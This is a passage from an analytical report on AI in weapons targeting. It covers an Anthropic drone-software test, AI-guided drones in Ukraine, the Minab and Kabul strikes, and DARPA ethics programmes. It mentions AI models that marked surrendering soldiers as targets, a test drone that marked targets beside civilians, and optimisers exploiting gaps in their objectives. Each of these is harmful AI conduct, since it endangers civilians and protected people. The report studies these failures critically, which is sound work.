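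The strike test provides little evidence about distinction, because at the start of each launch a marker showed the software which vehicle to hit. The test measured whether the software could track that vehicle and reach it. Models did not have to mark a target in an image themselves, as they do in some other tests. A hit on the marked vehicle would have counted even if it had been a school bus.

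Simulation also limits what the results show. The graphics were simpler than real scenery, which makes some of the work easier, but the camera was worse than many that armies use, and the models had no human partner. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as a lower bound. They strongly support the claim that stronger models write better flight software, but are only weak evidence of how often any fielded weapon would hit the wrong target.

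### AI guidance in Ukraine

Most of the field evidence from the war in Ukraine comes from people who make or use the drones. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although the ranges imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law claims that its guidance module multiplies hit rates by two to five, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

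Much of this gain comes from better guidance and has little to do with recognising targets. Usually, an operator chooses the target and the software takes over for the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. If the operator chose correctly, better guidance should mean fewer drones coming down in the wrong place. CSIS says armies can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which would also leave fewer stray explosives. But it also says precision is "not very high", because Ukrainian forces expect a drone to land within a reasonable radius rather than on an exact point. That margin of error may be acceptable when the target is a truck on an empty road, but very dangerous when it is beside a block of flats.

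Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that the number of hits using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. That increase could reflect the use of more drones rather than a higher hit rate. None of these figures shows how many hits were on civilians or civilian objects. A success rate of 80% against the targets that operators selected does not measure how often they selected the wrong ones.

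Some drones now appear to help select targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that analysts told the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet drones can identify and track targets after operators launch them towards an area. One analyst said the system was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) includes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024.

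### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The best-documented case of such a drone killing civilians is the attack of 6 July 2026 on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, described in the first section. The drone missed the object its software had reportedly selected. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to get round a building near the station. It hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

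The public evidence comes mainly from a *New York Times* investigation. According to Meduza's account of it, *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Drones that investigators recovered had cameras and small computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so specialists could read its stored images of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of object it had learned to attack.

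The evidence has gaps. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish newspaper report, notes that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its own target, since it could have been following a programmed route. The code is much stronger evidence. But the reporters photographed wreckage from other drones, and Meduza points out that the article does not show the remains of the one that killed the three people. An expert at CSIS said that, if the findings hold up, this is the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

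If the account is right, the software may have recognised the propane tanks correctly, but the drone failed to fly past the building. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it checked for people nearby, and without a radio link, nobody could have called it off. With better sensing, it might have flown round the wall and hit the tanks, where an explosion could have killed more people or fewer.

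### What testing can establish

Measuring how often a system fails takes a great many trials when failures are rare. In Ukraine's September trial, seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving armoured vehicle, and two hits were enough to pass. Six passed, according to a Censor.NET report, *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. A drone that hits half the time would pass such a trial half the time. Even three hits in three attempts would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a true hit rate below about 37%, because a drone with that hit rate would hit three times in a row about 5% of the time. Such a trial may be enough for an army that needs to buy guidance modules quickly, but it would be no basis for trusting a weapon to pick targets among civilians.

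To show with 95% confidence that a weapon mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for hostile ones, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 trials would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5%. If testers see one error, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would be too high for the road described at the start of this section. With 990 innocent vehicles, the detector would raise about one false alarm for every 9.5 correct ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be right, which is below the 95% threshold. To show that it met the threshold, testers would have to run it on about 6,000 innocent vehicles without a single false alarm.

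The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from a video of one truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The twelve launches within each of Anthropic's trials have the same problem to a lesser degree, because each launch used a revised version of the same software.

A successful demonstration can also be misleading, because a system's best run may be better than its average one. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, asked models to write software for a drone that had to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs' staff, working with AI coding agents, had set a standard for each of the five parts of the task. Over ten simulated runs, models matched the standard at least once on four parts, but the average result of the best model, Fable 5, matched it on only three. In a real flight, Fable 5's drone flew into a wall that the software mistook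 for a doorway.

A test result applies only to the conditions of the test. Three thousand summer trials without an error do not establish the error rate in snow, and if testers want the same assurance for ten different combinations of weather, terrain and traffic, they need about 30,000 trials. They can run that many cheaply in simulation, but they would then be measuring errors in the simulated world. A test of recognition also would not reveal that an army's records about a building were out of date, the problem raised by the Minab strike in Iran.

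CSIS says that target-recognition software needs continual updates with new battlefield data to keep up with the enemy's tricks. Each update can introduce new errors as well as remove old ones, so the results of earlier trials may no longer hold. An army can repeat a fixed set of tests after every update, but those tests may not cover tactics the enemy has adopted since. If Russian crews learn that a drone overlooks vehicles under a certain kind of netting, they will use more of it, and the drone's record against uncovered vehicles will be a poor guide to its later performance.

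## Does a better model of the world help when information is old or missing?

Armies choose many fixed targets from databases, sometimes years after anyone last examined the site. Until someone takes a new image of the site, whoever plans the strike has to judge whether the old entry is still good enough to act on. That judgement depends on the planner's world model, especially how well it captures the way sites change over time.

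### How to act on a partly hidden world

Decision theorists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. When it acts, the state may change, and the agent receives an observation, such as a picture or a radio signal, that gives an imperfect clue to the new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

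Let *b*(*s*) be the probability the agent gives to state *s*. After it takes action *a* and receives observation *o*, its new probability for each state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) = *P*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*).

The sum in the middle is a prediction. The agent takes each state the world might have been in, multiplies its probability by the chance that it has since turned into *s*′, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the prediction by the chance of seeing *o* if *s*′ were the true state. Dividing by the last term, the overall probability of seeing *o*, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

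To choose an action, the agent predicts the states and observations that each option could lead to, then picks the option with the highest expected value over the whole sequence. An action can therefore be worth taking purely for the information it provides. For example, photographing a depot may change the agent's next decision even though it has no effect on the ground.

The world model consists of the two sets of conditional probabilities, one for how the world changes and one for how it produces readings. Improving these probabilities is different from collecting more observations. An agent with an excellent model and no recent pictures can predict how sites tend to change, but it cannot know what happened at a particular site.

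### What learned world models add

Engineers used to write these probabilities by hand, but neural networks can now learn them from data. In 2025, researchers at Meta trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. It could then control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. To pick up and move an object, it predicted the results of many possible movements and chose those that would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. The predictions covered short movements of objects in front of a camera, which are much easier to predict than what has happened to a distant building since the last photograph of it.

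A network can also make accurate predictions without an accurate model of the world. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and three co-authors trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. When they adapted it to predict the gravitational forces behind those paths, its answers did not follow Newton's law. A 2024 study by Vafa and four co-authors examined a network trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Its directions were almost always valid, but the street map implied by its answers included impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about two-thirds.

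The Manhattan result is a warning for military use because the network's faults appeared only after the city changed. An army that tests a planning system only on places that match its records could miss the same weakness.

### A seven-year-old record

Suppose a database correctly lists a site as military, and 2% of such sites (an invented figure) turn civilian each year. If nobody checks the site for seven years, the chance that it is still military is 0.98⁷, or about 87%. The chance drops below the 95% threshold during the third year. With *H* = 19*B*, attacking after seven years based on the record alone has an expected value of about −1.6*B*.

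A system that treats the record as current skips this calculation and keeps the original near certainty year after year. A database does this by default, because an entry stays the same until someone edits it. A better world model corrects the error without any new information about the site, but only statistically. About 132 of 1,000 such records would be wrong, and the 2% rate doesn't help anyone tell which.

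Finding out requires looking at the site again. Suppose analysts reading a new picture are right 95% of the time, whether the site is military or civilian. The table shows how the picture's value depends on how confident the system was before seeing it.

| Confidence that the site is military | After a picture that looks military | After a picture that looks civilian | Value of the picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
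| 87% (seven-year-old record) | 99% | 26% | 0.70*B* |
| 98% (one-year-old record) | 99.9% | 72% | 0.31*B* |
| 99.9% (record treated as current) | Almost 100% | 98% | 0 |

With a seven-year-old record and no picture, the army's best choice is to hold back, for an expected gain of zero. With the picture, it can attack when the site looks military, and its expected gain is 0.70*B*. Taking the picture is therefore worthwhile if the drawbacks add up to less than 0.70*B*, counting flying time, the danger to the aircraft, any warning it gives the enemy and whatever the enemy does in the meantime. Waiting a day to check a building often does little harm, but an ammunition truck may get away during a ten-minute check.

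The bottom row is the dangerous case. A system that is 99.9% confident would stay above the 95% threshold even after seeing a picture that looks civilian. Since no result could change its decision, the system would calculate that checking has no value, even though its overconfidence is the reason the check is needed.

The legal duty of precaution requires feasible checks even when this calculation suggests they are not worthwhile, so the calculation is more useful for deciding which sites to check first. A check adds information only if it involves looking at the site or consulting a separate source about it. If ten officers read the same seven-year-old entry, the chance that it is still right remains 87%.

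### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon had not published its internal review of the strike by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most public information about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, including people involved in the review who spoke to Bloomberg.

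The school had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and base in one compound, and images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. A playground and sports markings also became visible. The building was still less than 100 yards from the naval installation, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). American records continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

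An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, identifies the database as MIDB, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, then used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

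The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's account, reports that planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets because diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

To handle that volume, the planners used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude model was embedded in Maven, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, says Maven's recommendations for that day included the school site.

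Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This may be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake.

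The target also passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders, and confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. The Pentagon has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on the team examined the site.

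No public evidence shows that an AI system decided on the strike. According to Bloomberg, Maven informed a process in which people made the decisions. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was not a finding of the review.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the attack and, in doing so, committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The investigators said US forces had acted recklessly (Ynet, 2026, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*). The mission's report is not binding and does not convict anyone.

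The mission asked US officials for information and a meeting, and received no reply. Lotz notes that the White House and the Pentagon did not immediately respond when the news site Axios asked about the findings. Earlier American statements had been inconsistent. By March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and in May the head of Central Command told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made". But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that late that month he also said, "I don't think it was us."

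The number of dead is still uncertain, and there was no complete list of names in July. EconoTimes gives the UN mission's count as 157 people, 123 of them children. In March, Livingstone cited UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, so some accounts give 168 as the total and others as the number of children.

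### What better software could have changed

The analyst's note never reached the target database, so no planner could have recovered it by reasoning about the database's contents. A more capable planner working from the same entry might have recommended the same building sooner. Fixing this part of the failure requires connected databases and enough analysts to keep them current. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the project that produced Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to fill targeting jobs.

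A better system might still have detected that something was wrong. The classification predated the fence, so it was at least ten years old. At the invented rate of 2% a year, its age alone would have cut confidence to about 82%. The pictures could have cut it much further. *The New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence would by then have been there for about three years, so even the outdated pictures would have contradicted the entry.

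In the table's example, a picture that looks civilian lowers confidence from 87% to 26%. But if software treats the old entry as 99.9% certain, the same picture lowers confidence only to 98%. So connecting the analyst's tool to the database might not have been enough. The system would also have had to treat entries as less reliable as they aged.

An accurate figure of 87% or 82% might also have helped the human reviewers. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not joined, requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school is not in military use. The reviewers at Minab were confident, so they had no doubt to trigger that presumption.

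A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that people may have missed and for anything that would rule the target out. Some targeting experts also want software to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

These ideas are sensible, but no public test shows how well Palantir's tools work. If an army ran a check on 1,000 seven-year-old records, with the same 95% accuracy as the pictures in the example, it would flag about 125 of the 132 sites that had become civilian and miss about seven. It would also wrongly flag about 43 sites that were still military. Analysts would then have to resolve all the flagged sites, perhaps in the same few days they were approving everything else.

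### Possibilities missing from the model

The 87% figure describes a gap that the system can represent. The system has "military" and "civilian" among its possible states and is unsure which is true, so it can work out how much a picture would help. It is in a much worse position if the truth is not among those states.

Suppose the software allows for only two possibilities, that a site is an active base or a disused one. The probability that it is a school is then zero, and no picture can raise it, because the update formula multiplies by that zero. If a picture shows a painted football pitch, the software can only compare how often active and disused bases have one. Soldiers play football, so the pitch may increase the probability it assigns to an active base.

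The formula provides a partial warning. Its last term, the overall probability of the observation, becomes very small when every state in the model makes the observation unlikely. Rows of small children crossing a yard each morning would be improbable at either kind of base, so software that monitors this term could refer the case to a person. The low value would show that the model's list of possibilities fits badly, but not what the list is missing. The football pitch would trigger no warning because it fits the wrong answer well enough.

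Greater intelligence helps here. A system with broad knowledge of how people use buildings is more likely to include schools, clinics, markets and shelters among a building's possible uses. It still cannot list every use people will find for a building in wartime.

### When the enemy chooses what the system sees

When a system lacks information, more pictures from the same satellite will usually help. They are less reliable against deception, because an opponent can anticipate the satellite and arrange what it will photograph. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Iran did this at Minab, where the school operated openly.

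Suppose again that the record is seven years old, but that the enemy now disguises some of its military sites, so that 40% of them look civilian in a new picture instead of 5%. The picture's value falls from 0.70*B* to about 0.40*B*, because the army now holds back from attacking many real targets. A system that knows about the disguises should also trust civilian appearances less, since a site that looks civilian in the picture now has a 73% chance of being military, up from 26%.

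A more capable system can reason about what an opponent would want it to see and look for evidence that is hard to fake. An opponent could paint a playground on a barracks in an afternoon, but would need hundreds of children to stage years of school mornings for passing satellites. A public map is easier to falsify than either, which is a weakness in the proposed comparison with Google Maps.

But suspecting a disguise also puts real schools at risk. A system that must be 95% confident before attacking would still hold back at 73%. A commander who valued the target highly enough to accept a 70% threshold would attack, although the same picture would have stopped him before the enemy began disguising its sites.

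## Can a machine model what people need and intend?

An up-to-date photograph can show that a building is now a school, but it can't always show whether the law protects a person. A soldier who is a lawful target may be protected a minute later, while still in the same uniform and trench, because he has decided to surrender.

### What the law asks about people

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I bans attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This includes people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

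To count as direct participation in hostilities under the ICRC's non-binding 2009 guidance, an act must be likely to cause military harm, injure protected people or damage protected objects. It must also cause that harm directly and serve one side against the other. Under this guidance, a civilian who drives shells to a gun that is firing almost certainly takes a direct part, but one who drives the same shells from a factory to a port does not. The truck is a military objective on both journeys, but on the way to the port an attacker must count the driver's death as civilian harm.

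| Situation | What a sensor can register | What someone has to infer | How appearances can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrender | Raised arms, a white cloth, a rifle on the ground | Whether the person means to stop fighting | A man with broken arms cannot raise them |
| Wounds | A body lying still or crawling | Whether the person can still fight | A sniper also lies still |
| Direct participation | A civilian digging, carrying or driving | What the activity is for and what it will lead to | Digging a drain can look like planting a mine |

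Surrender should be the easiest intention for a machine to recognise, because the person is trying to communicate it. But he has to know that a machine is watching and which signals it accepts, and a soldier may never see the drone that is about to attack him.

Judging direct participation in hostilities under the ICRC's guidance involves assessing the purpose an act serves, largely without regard to private motives. The circumstances can reveal that purpose, but judging it requires knowing what people in a particular place normally do.

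Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, argues that autonomous weapons cannot tell a combatant from a child, let alone recognise surrender. She is campaigning for binding rules and gives no test results. Some current AI models have marked surrendering soldiers as targets in tests. This is a good reason for alarm, but it does not show that machines cannot learn to recognise surrender.

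### The Kabul drone strike

People also misread intentions, even when they have hours to watch. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the airport in Kabul, an American drone strike in the city destroyed a white Toyota Corolla. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for the aid group Nutrition and Education International and had been carrying water, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2021). The strike killed him and nine members of his family. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) lists seven children aged 2 to 16 among the dead.

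The Intercept (2021) reported that American forces had watched Ahmadi for eight hours. Intelligence had warned of an imminent attack on the airport that might involve a white Corolla. Analysts saw him load a package into the boot and judged from its size and his careful handling that it held explosives, according to the *New York Times*' account of a military file, relayed in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. The *Times* obtained 66 redacted pages of the file through a lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

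Nearly two weeks after the strike, a senior official told NPR that Central Command still believed the target was legitimate. The official's only stated doubt was whether the driver had joined the plot willingly. The Pentagon later called the strike a "tragic mistake".

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official review of the Kabul drone strike and interviewed 29 people. He found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, communication breakdowns, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. The review also found that the strike team had missed evidence of a child at the site two minutes before the launch, according to Kaufman and Liebermann in *Air Force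 review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. The full report is classified.

Said told reporters that he had studied the data for weeks, while the strike team had only hours to decide from the same data, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. If he is right, the team already had enough pictures to raise doubts and mainly needed to interpret them better.

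He also warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from such an unusual one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* counters that his own account raises questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, found similar reasoning in older files. In May 2017, American forces attacked a vehicle because of its speed, and officials who reviewed the footage quickly identified the two dead as children.

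### What a better model of intention would have needed

Analysts can become falsely certain by reading too much into ordinary behaviour. Suppose one white Corolla in 10,000 is carrying a bomb and analysts notice four clues, such as careful loading or a stop at a suspicious building. If the clues are independent and each is three times as likely with a bomber as with an ordinary driver, together they multiply the odds by 81, but the chance that the car is carrying a bomb is still only about 0.8%. If analysts who expect a bomber treat each clue as twenty times as likely with a bomber, they would estimate the chance at about 94%.

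The intelligence warning justified a starting probability above one in 10,000, though Corollas were very common in Kabul. The clues were also far from independent, because an aid worker's job can explain the careful loading, the stops and the route all at once, just as a farmer's truck can cause errors in two cameras.

A better model of Ahmadi's intentions would therefore have needed information about where he worked, how aid workers spend their days and why someone in Kabul would take containers of water home. It would also have needed to give serious weight from the start to the possibility that he was doing his job, and to predict what he would do next under each explanation. A bomber would presumably have headed for the airport, but Ahmadi drove home.

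Software could help by considering several explanations and searching the footage for evidence against the leading one. It might do in minutes some of what took Said weeks. But if developers trained it on old strike files in which officers had labelled fast drivers as militants, it would learn to repeat the officers' mistakes. To correct those labels, someone has to find out who the dead were, and the public waited more than three years for the file on the 2017 strike.

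### Harm after the explosion

An attack can also kill people who were nowhere near it. Civilians depend on water, power, food and hospitals, and damage to one of these can cut off the others. Suppose an ammunition truck is parked beside an electricity substation that supplies a hospital and the pumps for a town's water. A simple estimate of the expected civilian deaths is

*I* + Σ *p* × *n* × *r*

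where *I* is the number of deaths expected from the blast. For each service, *p* is the chance that the outage outlasts people's reserves, *n* is the number of people who depend on the service, and *r* is the added risk of death that each of them would then face.

Suppose the blast has a 50% chance of killing one bystander, so *I* is 0.5. The hospital has generator fuel for three days, and repairs have a 20% chance of taking longer, in which case ten patients would die without their machines. That adds two expected deaths. If 40,000 people also lose their water in the same 20% of cases, and one in 10,000 of them dies as a result, that adds another 0.8. The total is 3.3 expected deaths, more than six times the figure for the blast alone.

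If the hospital instead has fuel for only one day, and repairs have a 60% chance of taking longer, expected patient deaths rise from two to six and the total rises to 7.3. In this case, an error about the hospital's fuel supply matters more than any error in predicting the blast.

A useful model would need data on which substation feeds which pump, how much fuel is left, whether engineers have spare parts and can travel safely, and whether people have wells. Much of this changes during a war, as families flee and generators use up their fuel. The people who have this information are often local engineers, doctors and aid workers, who may have good reason not to share it with an army.

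Lawyers disagree about how far ahead an attacker must look when judging proportionality. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual counts deaths expected very soon after a connected hospital loses power, but excludes harms that are too remote. Disease from dirty water weeks later is harder to classify. Better forecasts might widen an army's duties, because harm it can predict is harder to dismiss as unforeseeable.

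### Ethical goal functions

Someone has to tell the machine how much people's needs and intentions matter. In *Telling autonomous systems what to do* (2018), Peter Werkhoven, Leon Kester and Mark Neerincx argue that people cannot write a procedure for every situation an autonomous system might meet. They propose giving the system a goal function instead, which scores possible outcomes and includes rules and moral values. They also argue that machines need to understand human behaviour to work with people.

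Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, develop the idea for AI in general. They argue that a score based only on the final result leaves out too much of what people care about. Killing a man who has raised his hands and killing him by accident in crossfire leave the same number dead, but most people judge them very differently. Their function therefore scores the situation before the action (*s*), the action (*a*) and the situation afterwards (*s*′) together:

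*U*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = Σₙ Σᵢ *w*ₙᵢ *f*ₙᵢ(*C*ᵢ)

Each *C*ᵢ is a group of measurable facts, such as how many days a town goes without water. For each group, person *n* chooses a function *f*, which turns the facts into a score, and a weight *w*, which reflects how much those facts matter. Each person's weights add up to 1. The formula adds up everyone's scores, but the law can rule out some actions regardless of their total.

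People would have to agree on which facts to list, how to add them up and how to check the results, for example by measuring public satisfaction with the system, but they would not have to agree on the weights. Aliman and Kester suggest showing participants simulated events in films or virtual reality and measuring how pleasant or unpleasant they find them. They would repeat the process at regular intervals, like an election. They leave the experiments to future work.

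A weapon's score for a strike depends heavily on whose values are included. Suppose a strike scores +1 for military gain and −1 for cutting off a village's water. A citizen of the attacking country who gives the gain a weight of 0.7 and the water 0.3 scores the strike at +0.4, while a villager with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 scores it at −0.8. The total is +40 with 100 such citizens and no villagers, but −20 with 50 of each. Aliman and Kester's sum covers the participating members of a society, and an army is unlikely to include people from a village it is about to attack. Whoever is included, the function can also omit something important, and a powerful optimiser may exploit the gap.

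### Matching a machine to a trusted medic

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, approaches the problem through individuals. In 2022 it announced In the Moment, a programme on difficult decisions that have no agreed right answer (DARPA, 2022). The programme began with medical triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties.

Researchers give a medic a set of scenarios and measure how strongly certain attributes shape the medic's answers. They then configure an AI decision-maker to match that profile. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes a version in which a language model scores each option on the attributes and a separate statistical step produces the recommendation. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a dataset in which each scenario's author labeled possible answers as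 high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion, and at least one other researcher reviewed each label.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff. They tended to trust an AI more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, or roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to one of two AI systems, they chose the one matched to their own decisions 85% of the time. This does not show that they would prefer the AI to a human colleague, or that its patients would do better.

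A closer match can also mean worse treatment. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop him. An AI without special instructions treats the thief first. When set to weigh moral desert, it treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a medic who did this with wounded soldiers would break the law. McVay and colleagues also measured how far medics favour patients from their own unit, and an AI could copy that preference just as closely.

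The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and moved to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. In a separate trial of the methods in October 2025, British medics judged the decisions of a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The British government's account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results.

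### Measuring ethical difficulty

DARPA's other programme, ASIMOV, does concern autonomous weapons, though it doesn't build them. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, and the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted that nobody knew whether the goal was possible.

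In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) of the University of New South Wales examine how to combine several ethical measures when a computer runs too many simulations for people to judge each one. They suggest dividing harm to civilians into physical, functional, economic, psychological and social kinds. They then assume that someone has found acceptable measures, but finding them is the hardest part of modelling what people need.

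Akay and colleagues propose weighting each measure by how much it varies across the simulations, and they leave the final choice to the commander. If casualties are high in every scenario, they do little to distinguish the options and should receive less weight. This may help a commander choose among plans with similarly high casualties, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to attack at all.

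In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated drone with DARPA funding. They do not say that the work is part of ASIMOV, but two of their employers, Kitware and Duality, work on that programme, according to a Duality AI press release (2025). They broke five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 behaviours that a computer can check in a simulation. Each has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone's score for a group of tasks is the lowest difficulty among those it passed. A separate "confidence" figure is the share of tasks it passed.

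The score can be interpreted only alongside the confidence level, because failing a task can raise the score. In the researchers' example, a drone that passes tasks of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30, with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest task, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67%.

"Ethical difficulty" can also refer to physical conditions. In the vehicle-recognition example, it depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day. A military truck outside a school at noon in clear weather would count as easy, although deciding whether to attack it could be very hard. The drone experiment came closer to the moral problem by varying the number of civilians and how near they were.

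Diller and colleagues ran a drone's simple search program in 215 configurations. It classified civilians and enemy forces well and usually completed its mission. But even in the easier configurations, it did poorly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, and the researchers concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. Their conditions for engaging a target include a confident detection, views from several angles and consistent labels, but nothing about bystanders.

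### From knowing to protecting

REBAR's drone could recognise civilians and still mark targets beside them. The same gap would remain in a system that understood much more about people, because an estimate of what they need does not determine what the system does with it. Suppose a planner scores each option as

*M* − *λD*

where *M* is its military value, *D* is the civilian harm it would cause, including delayed harm, and *λ* is the weight people have given to that harm. Attacking the truck beside the substation has an *M* of 5 and a *D* of 3.3. Waiting until the truck drives away has an *M* of 4, because it might escape, and a *D* of 0.3. If *λ* is 1, waiting wins by 3.7 to 1.7. If *λ* is zero, attacking at once wins by 5 to 4. An army that wants to make civilians suffer could set *λ* to −1, and attacking at once would win by 8.3 to 4.3. The forecast of harm is identical in all three cases.

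A map of who depends on which well can help an army keep the water running. The army can also use it to demand information in return for water, cut off the supply, or find people who have to come out to drink. Hehir similarly argues that software that separates friend from foe could also be used to target and kill particular people or groups.

In people, understanding often leads to care. A pilot who learns that ten patients depend on a generator may refuse to bomb the substation. But interrogators and con artists also understand their victims well, so the link is unreliable even in humans. In the *ALIGN* example, the AI had the same facts about both patients each time, but changing its instructions reversed its decision.

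Knowledge is still necessary, because an attacker who cares about the patients but doesn't know about the generator may kill them anyway. For that knowledge to protect anyone, the system's objective has to count civilians on both sides, and the system must be firmly prohibited from acts that no military gain can justify, such as shooting people who have surrendered. It also has to be able to act on a warning by waiting, choosing another weapon or stopping the attack.

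Those safeguards have to work even against orders from the people in charge. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the programme. That would protect civilians if the commander wanted to spare them, but it would also help a commander who wanted to starve a town. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on drinking-water works to deny civilians water, and the system cannot enforce that rule if the commander can change *λ*. Someone outside the chain of command would have to control the prohibitions, see who is using the data on civilian needs, and check afterwards whether the water stayed on.

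## How can optimising a moral objective produce worse conduct?

Suppose the commander does want to spare civilians, and nobody can tamper with *λ*. The planning software still needs something it can calculate, so it gives each plan a score of

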